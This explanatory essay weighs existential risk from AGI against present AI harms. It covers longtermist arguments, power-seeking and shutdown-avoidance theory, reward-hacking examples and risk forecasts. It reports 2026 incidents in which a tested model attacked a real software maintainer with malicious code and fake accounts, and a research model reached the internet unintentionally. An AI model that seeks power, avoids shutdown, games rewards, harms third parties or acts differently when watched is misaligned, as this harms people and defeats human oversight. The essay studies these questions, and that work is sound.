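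*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity will, or won't, survive a billion years. Even a little doubt can greatly change the value of reducing extinction risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone is 99% sure the risk will stay at 20% a century, but sees a 1% chance that the danger ends after this century and humanity then lasts another million years. Halving this century's risk would add about 10.5 centuries to humanity's expected future, nearly all of them from the 1% scenario, compared with half a century if the risk were certain to stay at 20%.

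### People who might never exist

Another objection is that failing to create someone wrongs nobody, because a person who is never conceived can't miss being alive. On such "person-affecting" views, it is good to improve people's lives but not to add more people with good lives. Extinction would then be terrible for those it killed, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument about extinction depends on rejecting person-affecting views. They reply that AI could also make the future much worse while leaving it populated. A dictator might use AI to crush all opposition and then hand power to a system that enforces the same ideology for as long as civilisation lasts. A great many people would live under it, and how badly their lives go can matter on a person-affecting view. The reply is less convincing if an AI takes over and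 kills everyone, because the future population might then consist entirely of machines. Anyone who believes machines can't have welfare would think there was nobody left to help.

On a narrower version of the view, two futures can't be compared if they contain different people. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations a world with strict AI laws would contain different people from a world without them. But climate policy also changes who is born, so the narrow view would imply that governments have no duty to prevent the damage from warming, most of which will fall on people not yet alive. Greaves and MacAskill think that conclusion is clearly wrong. On the narrow view, the harm that a biased benefits system does to the unborn grandchildren of the families it wrongs wouldn't count either.

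One could also reject equal weight and discount future welfare, as an investor discounts future money. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount would defeat their argument. With ten billion lives a century and a discount of 1% a year, the whole future, however long, counts for only about ten billion lives. They reply that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided, and in a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, only 38% agreed that welfare should count equally whenever it occurs.

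### Guessing at distant effects

People may be unable to improve the far future, because they may not know which actions would help and the effects of those actions may not last.

Philosophers call the first problem cluelessness. Even a shopping trip may change who is born centuries from now, but nobody can tell whether that change will be good or bad, so it is reasonable to treat such effects as cancelling out. Large, deliberate attempts to shape history are more troubling. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have spread Christianity by force without considering the benefits of science.

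They answer that a choice can be a good bet given the information people have. Research intended to make AI safer may backfire, but it would be too pessimistic to consider that as likely as success. This is plausible for research on detecting dangerous systems, but less so for broader strategies. In 2021 Greaves and colleagues gave work at OpenAI as an example of how to steer AI towards the right values. A year later OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a commercial race. Even now it is hard to say whether the company has made the future safer, let alone what difference it will make in a million years.

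Cluelessness about distant effects applies to present harms too, because the long-run effects of fixing a benefits system are as hard to predict as those of reducing the risk from AGI. It is a reason to put present harms first only if the unknown effects roughly cancel out, so that the decision rests on the effects people can foresee.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney examines the second difficulty by including events that would wipe out whatever an action achieved. If people prevent extinction now but another catastrophe kills everyone in 50,000 years, the benefit ends then. It would also end then if, had humanity gone extinct, another intelligent species would have evolved by that time to take its place.

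Tarsney compares two uses for $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Work on existential risk, on a deliberately cautious assumption, would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If humanity then enjoys six billion healthy years of life annually, the expected gain is 0.00012 healthy years for each year the effect lasts. The effect would have to last about 83 million years to match the gain from public health.

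That condition is very demanding, but it assumes that humanity stays on Earth. If people settle other stars, many more lives are at stake, and work on existential risk is the better choice as long as the cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. The condition is also easier to meet under more generous assumptions. If $1 million improved the odds of survival by one in ten billion, and the future contained 100 times as much welfare each year as today, even one such event every 170 years would be rare enough.

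Nobody knows how often cancelling events will happen, so Tarsney also tries giving optimistic scenarios a small chance. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle space and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that these events happen no more than once in a million years. Work on existential risk is then at least 47 times as valuable as public health, but almost all of that value comes from the one-in-a-million chance that both conditions hold.

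### Bets on tiny probabilities

Many people refuse to let such scenarios determine what they do. Suppose someone can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives on average, so expected value favours it by a factor of a thousand. But it will almost certainly save nobody, and the 1,000 people will die. Philosophers call a rule fanatical if it requires such gambles, and Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

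They reply that rules which avoid fanaticism have serious problems of their own. Imagine a series of gambles that starts with a certain, modest benefit. Each gamble is very slightly less likely to pay off than the one before but offers a much bigger prize. Anyone who prefers the certain benefit to the last gamble must at some point refuse to accept a slightly lower chance of winning, however large the prize, which also seems unreasonable.

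A more practical reply is that the probabilities are not always tiny. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. Greaves and MacAskill believe that a society could reduce AI risk by more than one in a million. They are less confident about individuals, because a $10,000 donation might change the risk by only one in ten billion. The objection could therefore apply to a donor but not to a government. It also concerns the chance that a particular effort prevents a catastrophe, which can be tiny even if the catastrophe is quite likely.

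These replies assume that someone can estimate the probabilities. Loi and colleagues, in AlgorithmWatch's position paper, call the longtermists' calculations falsely precise. An expert's estimate for AGI is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, unlike the odds for a coin, which repeated tosses can establish. Loi and colleagues also suspect that the method favours dangers with short causal chains, which are easier to model, over slower ones such as the erosion of democracy, though they say this needs further research.

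Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint, and admit that pessimistic enough figures would reverse their conclusion. They call those figures unreasonable but accept that this is contentious. The complaint is a good reason to distrust any exact ratio between the value of two programmes, but not much reason to ignore AGI, because a foundation that spends everything on present harms is also implicitly judging the odds.

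### Rights that a sum cannot override

Loi and colleagues also accuse longtermists of false neutrality. Putting extinction first looks impartial because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. But future lives are easier to add up than dignity or justice, so the method gives less weight to moral views that don't reduce to quantities. In their view, a person's moral worth is not a quantity that a larger quantity can outweigh. Loi and colleagues are right that the sums are not neutral, because comparing options only by total welfare already takes a side in moral philosophy.

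It is less clear that appealing to rights supports putting near-term harms first. People often understand rights as limits on what anyone may do, whatever the benefit. Greaves and MacAskill accept such limits, and deny that a better distant future would have justified the guillotine in revolutionary France. Their claim about duty applies only where the best option involves no serious wrong. A donor who funds research on AGI risk instead of chatbot audits violates nobody's rights.

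Rights matter more when the decision-maker is responsible for the harm. X couldn't defend a tool that undresses children in photos by promising to spend the profits on AGI safety. The Dutch state owes compensation to the parents it wronged, and it can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the money would do more good elsewhere. Governments also have to protect people from companies that violate their rights, so a regulator has less freedom than a philanthropist to put AGI first.

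Other critics object to adding up small benefits at all. Suppose a government can either save ten known patients or reduce everybody's risk of dying in an AGI catastrophe by one in 100 million. With eight billion people alive, the second option saves 80 lives on average. Some philosophers would still save the patients, because each of them would otherwise die, while nobody else would gain more than a tiny reduction in risk.

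Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would also excuse a Briton from fighting in the Second World War, because one more soldier hardly changes any other person's chances. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, since the soldier isn't giving up an opportunity to save many identified people.

Someone unsure which moral theory is correct might try to average across them. Tarsney warns that the theory that assigns the largest values would then tend to determine the choice, even if the person had little confidence in it. Loi and colleagues object to this dominance, and philosophers disagree about whether averaging moral theories this way makes sense.

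### How much longtermism would change

Even if the argument succeeds, it may ask for less than its critics fear. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish two versions that differ in three ways:

| | Minimal | Expansive |
|---|---|---|
| What would improve the far future | Perhaps only reducing a few risks from technology | Many different kinds of action |
| Whose decisions it affects | Philanthropists, talented people choosing careers, some policymakers | Nearly everyone's, in nearly every choice |
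| How much it might require | Perhaps less than 2% of world output | Possibly more than 50% |

Greaves and Tarsney think the standard arguments support only the minimal version of longtermism. The difference in cost between the versions depends on how quickly further spending becomes less useful. In their example, the world spends 0.001% of its output, about $1 billion a year, on existential risk, and each doubling of that sum brings the same extra benefit. If another dollar spent this way does ten times as much good as a dollar given to the world's poorest people, the best level of spending is below 1% of output, but it rises to about 71% if the dollar does 10,000 times as much good. They report that longtermists hold views at both ends of this range.

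Minimal longtermism is compatible with most work on present harms. A transport minister can't legally give the bus budget to AI researchers, and an official in charge of faulty benefits software is in a similar position. The far future may not affect which of their available options is best. The conflict with prioritizing present harms is therefore mainly over money and careers that could go to either problem.

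Even there, the two sides might want some of the same things. Greaves and Tarsney describe a possible future in which direct work on existential risk soon runs out of good opportunities. Effective government, a sound economy and free, well-educated citizens would then be the best way to reduce the risk further.

### Which moral views favour the near term

Applied to the choice between AGI and present harms, the main moral views lead to different results:

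| Moral view | Effect on near-term priority |
|---|---|
| Add up all welfare, present and future, and choose by expected value | Opposes it, unless work on AGI achieves almost nothing or the risk of extinction is certain to stay high |
| Discount future welfare | Leaves it to the facts |
| Count only effects on people who will exist anyway | Leaves it to the facts |
| Ignore tiny probabilities | Favours it for some small donors, but leaves it to the facts for governments |
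| Put one person's grave loss before tiny benefits to many | Favours it when the money would rescue people from such a loss |
| Put right the wrongs you are responsible for first | Favours it for the company or state responsible |
| Help those who are worst off today first | Favours it, as long as the harms in question fall on them |

Giving extra weight to the worst off, whenever they live, does not by itself favour the near term, because people in a ruined future could be worse off than anyone alive now. Greaves and MacAskill argue that strong longtermism still holds under this weighting.

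Premise 4 is therefore defensible, but on several of these views it isn't enough to settle whether present harms should come first. Even if unborn people aren't counted, a 1% chance that AGI kills everyone alive is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Whether this risk should come before present harms depends on how realistic the 1% estimate is and how much anyone could reduce the risk.

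## How likely an AGI catastrophe is, and how much can be done about it now

According to premise 3 of the near-term argument, an AGI catastrophe is too uncertain, or too hard to prevent by work done now, to take priority. To judge that, a reader needs to know how such a catastrophe might happen, how likely it is, and how much a given effort would reduce the risk.

### Why an AI might seek power

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes from AI to human extinction. People might cause a disaster with AI, by accident or on purpose, for instance by using it to design a deadly pathogen. Or an AI might pursue goals that conflict with human interests and be impossible for people to stop. Researchers have paid more attention to this loss of control, which usually involves AGI or something more capable.

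The best-known argument for expecting a loss of control is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system could seek power without being programmed to want it. Whether its task is to cure a disease or to make money, a system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, has more computers and can stop people from changing its instructions. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals have reason to want the same means.

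The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a six-step argument on this idea, which David Thorstad sets out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. By 2070, it runs:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems with the right goals than "misaligned" ones that still look attractive enough to use.
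4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion depends on every step. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given the steps before it, the chance of catastrophe is 26%. If each has a 50% chance, it is less than 2%. People who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore disagree widely about the risk.

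### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but points out that agents usually have several goals. A person who could use more money won't necessarily rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because most people also care about others and about the law. Carlsmith's argument depends on AI wanting power so much that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it, not just on AI sometimes wanting power.

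Defenders of the argument reply that an AI may lack such scruples, because developers can't specify exactly what they want and reward something measurable instead. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines a system that has the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test more drugs. Real cases are milder. Researchers rewarded a simple agent for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, began to collect keys and ignore the chests.

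Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems, and that slightly wrong goals are not enough for a catastrophe. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. Language models also understand instructions much better than the tomato agent did. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

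This is weak evidence about how a more capable system would act, because a model can describe the right action and then do something else. A system with dangerous goals would also have a reason to hide them, as Thorstad acknowledges.

### A theorem about staying switched on

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to state the argument mathematically. In their model, an agent moves between states of the world and receives some reward in each. They proved, roughly, that under most ways of assigning rewards to states, the agent does best by keeping its options open. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, so under most assignments it does better to avoid it.

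In a simplified example, an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and each is equally likely to carry the highest reward. Avoiding shutdown is then the agent's best choice in three cases out of four. With 100 possible states, it is the best choice in 99 cases out of 100.

Thorstad's first objection is that a system could want to stay switched on without wanting to disempower humanity. The theorem might explain why people would struggle to turn off a system that already wanted to take over, but not why a system would want that. Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, has argued that disempowering people could even reduce an AI's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

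The result also depends on how the modeller represents shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and from which it can never return. If 97 of the 100 states are in Dreamland, the same reasoning implies that the agent will nearly always choose to go there. If a sensible agent would instead treat those 97 states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and this undermines the original result too.

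Finally, the theorem covers all possible rewards, but training produces some goals far more often than others. Most people would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, and that isn't just luck, even though the opposite preference is possible in theory. Similarly, a capable system with reasonably good training might be unlikely to end up with murderous goals, however many such goals are possible.

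These objections show that nobody has proved that a wide range of AI systems would seek catastrophic power, but they are not evidence that AI is safe. In step 4 of his argument, Carlsmith claims only that some systems will seek such power, and a single powerful one could be enough to cause a catastrophe if nobody could undo the damage.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a year before Thorstad's paper, Tarsney (2025) reached a conclusion between the two positions. Tarsney thinks the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but may not predict much, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If that is right, nobody can safely experiment on the systems that matter most.

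### Two failures of control in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

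The researchers later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. This weakens the reassurance Thorstad draws from GPT-4o's answer about tumours, because here a model acted wrongly despite giving the right moral answer.

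OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Both incidents are good evidence that leading developers and testers don't fully control their models. They are poor evidence about extinction, because neither shows that a model sought power for its own sake, could have resisted a determined attempt to stop it, or could have killed anyone. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

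*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that for AI to cause extinction, a failure would have to spread around the world, people would have to be unable to stop it, and survivors would have to be unable to adapt or recover. People live in widely separated places and very different conditions, so many might survive even an unprecedented disaster. Each stage needs its own evidence. The July attack provides evidence about how a failure might start, but little about the later stages.

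### Can better human behaviour remove the risk?

Some critics think people can deal with the danger without studying AGI. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct one such case from comments in the media, and call it the argument from human frailty. On this argument, AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, ignorant, greedy or malicious. Society already has good reasons to guard against these failings, and doing so would also reduce any existential risk, so there is little need to devote significant resources to AGI scenarios.

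The July test partly supports this argument. People had chosen to give the model internet access and switch off its safeguards. If they had cut the connection, the model couldn't have attacked a real project, and they didn't need a theory of superintelligence to see that.

Researchers have to study what an AGI might do to know which human mistakes would be most dangerous. Rules that stop an agency from using faulty benefits software don't cover how a laboratory should contain a system that hides its abilities.

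The claim that human failings are always necessary is also vague. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work separately and each act reasonably, but whose discoveries are dangerous in combination. A defender of the claim could call their lack of coordination a human failing, but then nearly every harm from technology would count as one, and the argument would be no help in deciding what to fix. Some failings may also be impossible to fix well enough, which would matter a great deal if humanity had only one chance.

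### Can people stop in time?

Another argument, set out in detail in Noema in 2023, is that people would have many opportunities to intervene. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres. To manage without people, it would need automated mines, factories, ships and power stations, and people could reconsider at each step towards automating them. Governments could also refuse to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the advice "don't build one" about a doomsday computer.

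Swoboda and colleagues doubt that these checkpoints would work once there is a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything. It might earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into weapons systems and store copies of itself in many places. It might also have prepared for being switched off long before anyone tried.

That reply is convincing for a system with all these abilities, but less so for one only somewhat more capable than its makers. If a system still needed thousands of workers to keep its data centres running, they could stop it by refusing to work. The later checkpoints may therefore gradually become less reliable as systems improve and people depend on them more.

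Swoboda and colleagues consider the checkpoint before a superintelligence is built more promising. To use it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and competitors would have to agree not to build it. But new abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly, and no AI laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in its 2023 open letter.

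The record since then is slightly better. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September shows that a leading company will stop work, at least briefly, over a safety problem. Governments have also begun to intervene. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

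But a short pause at one company is much easier than a long one that every competitor must join. Checkpoints also work only if somebody has developed tests that can detect the danger and has the authority to act on the results. So the argument better supports starting that work early than putting it off.

### What the forecasts measure

Personal estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, often called p(doom), span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Axios reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10–20% from Hinton, while Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton admits that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

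In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high numbers. Before the event, held at Harvard, its organisers asked the audience a similar question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most.

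The Forecasting Research Institute instead ran a tournament, introduced in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, from June to October 2022. The institute's newer panel, surveyed in May and June 2026, estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Its members gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) cites another estimate from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts.

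| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI, with no date | 5% (median) |
| Specialists in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% (mean) |
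| Experts on the 2026 panel, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (median) |
| The same experts, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% (median) |

The last two rows cover disasters that could fall far short of extinction. A disaster that killed 10% of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors, so the same experts would presumably give extinction a lower probability. The much higher percentages from Saeri and colleagues' panel are for a far lower threshold of a million deaths or comparable losses.

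Even the format of a question can change the answer. In another survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in odds of one in some number, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Many people evidently have no settled estimate of the risk.

Nobody can check forecasts of an AGI catastrophe in time to use them. For short-term progress, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate for a set of tests related to AI research. But predicting next year's test scores is very different from predicting whether people will lose control of a system that doesn't exist yet.

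Discussion doesn't necessarily bring estimates closer together. In one project, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent months examining one another's arguments. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and they converged little. *Why They Disagree*, which used language models to compare the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast, suggests that values are a small part of the disagreement. On existential risk, about two thirds of the basic disagreements concerned cause and effect or predictions about the future, and only about 11% concerned values. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

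*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. This may partly explain their lower estimates of the risk, although people who have studied AI safety closely may have chosen it because they were already worried.

This evidence doesn't support a precise figure, but it makes treating the risk as zero hard to defend. Even the superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical, put the chance of human extinction from AI at about one in 260.

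### How soon AGI might arrive

The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* thinks AGI will probably arrive this century, whereas the case for leaving the problem to later generations assumes it is a long way off. The panel considered AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Together, these answers imply an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

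The panel answered in April and May 2026, and progress may already be ahead of its expectations. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

AI companies are also trying to automate their own research. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company now aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

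In a November follow-up, OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

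An automated researcher would not necessarily be an AGI, and a company's target is not a forecast. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than some of these measurements suggest, because research has many bottlenecks, and people still choose its priorities. Not everyone expects AGI sooner than they did before. 80,000 Hours justified its change of strategy by the possibility of "AGI by 2030" until January 2026, when it changed this to "within the next decade".

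The speed of AI progress affects how large the risk is as well as when it arrives. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. Panel members explained that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected gradual progress, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This is one expert's judgement, but he used to be more optimistic about making AI safe.

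### Counting only people alive today

The following comparison counts only the eight billion people now alive, and uses invented figures for two programmes that cost the same.

If AGI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected death toll is 80 million. A safety programme that cut that risk by a thousandth, to 0.999%, would save 80,000 lives on average.

The other programme deals with a present harm to 50 million people. Each of them loses the equivalent of 2% of a life, or about a year and a half out of 80 years, so the total loss is equivalent to a million lives. If the programme removes a tenth of the harm, it saves the equivalent of 100,000 lives, which makes it somewhat better than the safety programme.

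This ranking is fragile. The table gives the average number of lives the safety programme would save under different assumptions, for comparison with the 100,000 from the programme on present harms:

| Chance that AGI kills everyone | Programme cuts the risk by a ten-thousandth | By a thousandth | By a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 1% | 8,000 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
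| 10% | 80,000 | 800,000 | 8 million |

If the safety programme cuts the risk by a thousandth, it is the better choice once the risk is above 1.25%. It saves eight times as much as the other programme if the risk is 10%, but less than a tenth as much if the risk is 0.1%. Most of the group forecasts fall between 0.1% and 10%, so people who agree about everything else could reasonably rank the two programmes differently.

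If future generations are counted, the ranking no longer depends on these details. Greaves and MacAskill consider 10²⁴ future lives a minimum. With that many, cutting a 1% risk by a thousandth would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and save 10¹⁹ lives on average. Even the least favourable combination in the table, a 0.1% risk cut by a ten-thousandth, would save 10¹⁷ lives on average, a trillion times as many as the programme on present harms. Longtermists can therefore put AGI first even if they think the risk is small and hard to reduce. Someone who counts only living people can reach the same conclusion if the risk is larger or the programme more effective.

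Noema compares concern about AI extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. The comparison has some force against calculations that rely on enormous numbers of future people. It doesn't apply to the table, where no loss is infinite and the smallest risk is one in a thousand.

The essay also points out that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a large impact is very unlikely. The same arithmetic can explain that choice. If an asteroid had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, a programme that cut the risk by a thousandth would save eight lives on average. AGI would deserve similar treatment if a catastrophe from it were similarly unlikely, but the forecasts in this section are far higher than one in a million.

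A fairer objection is that the table counts every death as the loss of a whole life. Someone who is 40 now and would otherwise live to 80 would lose only 16 years in a catastrophe in 2050, and some of today's older people would already have died. Counting years instead of deaths would favour the programme on present harms, especially if AGI is decades away. This is one reason timing matters more to someone who cares only about people now alive than to a longtermist.

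### The number nobody can measure

The table's columns, which depend on tractability, are even more uncertain than its rows. Many people have tried to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but there is no comparable body of forecasts for how much of the risk a particular programme would remove. The reasons 80,000 Hours gives for acting early suggest that such work could be useful, but they aren't enough to tell whether a given project would cut the risk by a hundredth, by a millionth or not at all.

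Safety work could even increase the risk, for example by making a dangerous product easier to sell. If a programme had a 60% chance of cutting a 1% risk by a thousandth and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, it would save 16,000 lives on average, compared with 80,000 if the cut were certain.

Researchers can measure some intermediate results. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the UK AI Security Institute tested them in the July scenario. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. OpenAI can measure how long it takes to stop a model. Nobody knows how to convert either result into a change in the probability of extinction.

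The figure of a tenth for the present-harm programme is invented too, and real programmes often achieve less than expected. But a government that repairs its benefits software can count the families it wrongly accuses before and after the repair, and change or abandon the programme if the number hasn't fallen. People who work on AGI risk have no similar count with which to check whether their work is helping.

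This uncertainty is a fair reason to give less weight to confident claims that an AGI project is the best use of money, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. OpenAI has already had to contain a model that reached the internet when it wasn't meant to, so there is useful work to do now, contrary to what Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars implied. Tests for dangerous behaviour and reliable ways to disconnect and stop a model are useful for existing systems, but it is still unknown how well they would work on a much more capable one.

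## Whether present harms can add up to a permanent loss

Longtermists who put AGI first usually assume that AI's present harms, however serious, won't damage humanity's long-term prospects. If some of those harms could add up to a loss from which humanity never recovered, even a longtermist might have reason to deal with them first. One could then argue for putting present harms first without relying on premise 4, the claim that the far future doesn't override people alive now.

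Researchers have proposed several ways present harms could add up to a permanent loss. Some of these require AI far more advanced than the systems causing harm today, which makes them weaker arguments for putting present harms first.

### Small failures and a final shock

The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the AI version of this the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence abruptly causes human extinction or irreversible decline. Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions from AI gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

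The proposed mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. A disruption starts in one place, such as automated trading, and spreads because the economy, politics and the military depend on each other. Feedback can then make it worse, as when citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Eventually society passes a threshold beyond which a small disturbance has a huge effect.

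Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the authorities riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

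The trigger in this story is an enormous disaster, although under the hypothesis a modest shock could be enough. A healthy society might also struggle after such an attack, so it is unclear how much the earlier harms contribute. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the thresholds lie and how to quantify the risk. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because any society that is still standing may not have reached its threshold yet.

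### Making other dangers worse

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the weaker claim that current and near-term AI could be an existential risk factor. An existential risk factor is a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being such a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is a common example. Humanity might survive the war, but the fighting could lead countries to develop or use more dangerous weapons.

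They propose that AI already in use could be such a factor. Social media algorithms that spread false claims about vaccines could make a deadly pandemic harder to contain. Rivalry over AI between nuclear powers could make a first strike more likely. A race could also lead developers to neglect safety when they build AGI, and a present problem would then add to the danger that futurists fear most.

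The importance of a risk factor depends on the size of the danger it adds to. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an unrecoverable pandemic this century is 1% and false information raises it by a tenth, or 0.1 percentage points. If the chance were 0.01%, the same false information would add 0.001 points. So people who are alarmed about AGI have more reason than most to worry about an AI race. People who think all existential risks are tiny can't consistently claim that present AI adds much to them.

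Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately say little about AI's benefits, so they don't establish that its overall effect is harmful. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that AI could help monitor infectious diseases and cut carbon emissions. A system that detects outbreaks early might reduce the risk from pandemics more than false information increases it.

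In one of their pathways, AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe even without a separate danger.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions depend on their work. States tax workers and rely on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could live off taxes on AI companies and would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The paper compares this to countries that live off oil revenue, which are less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

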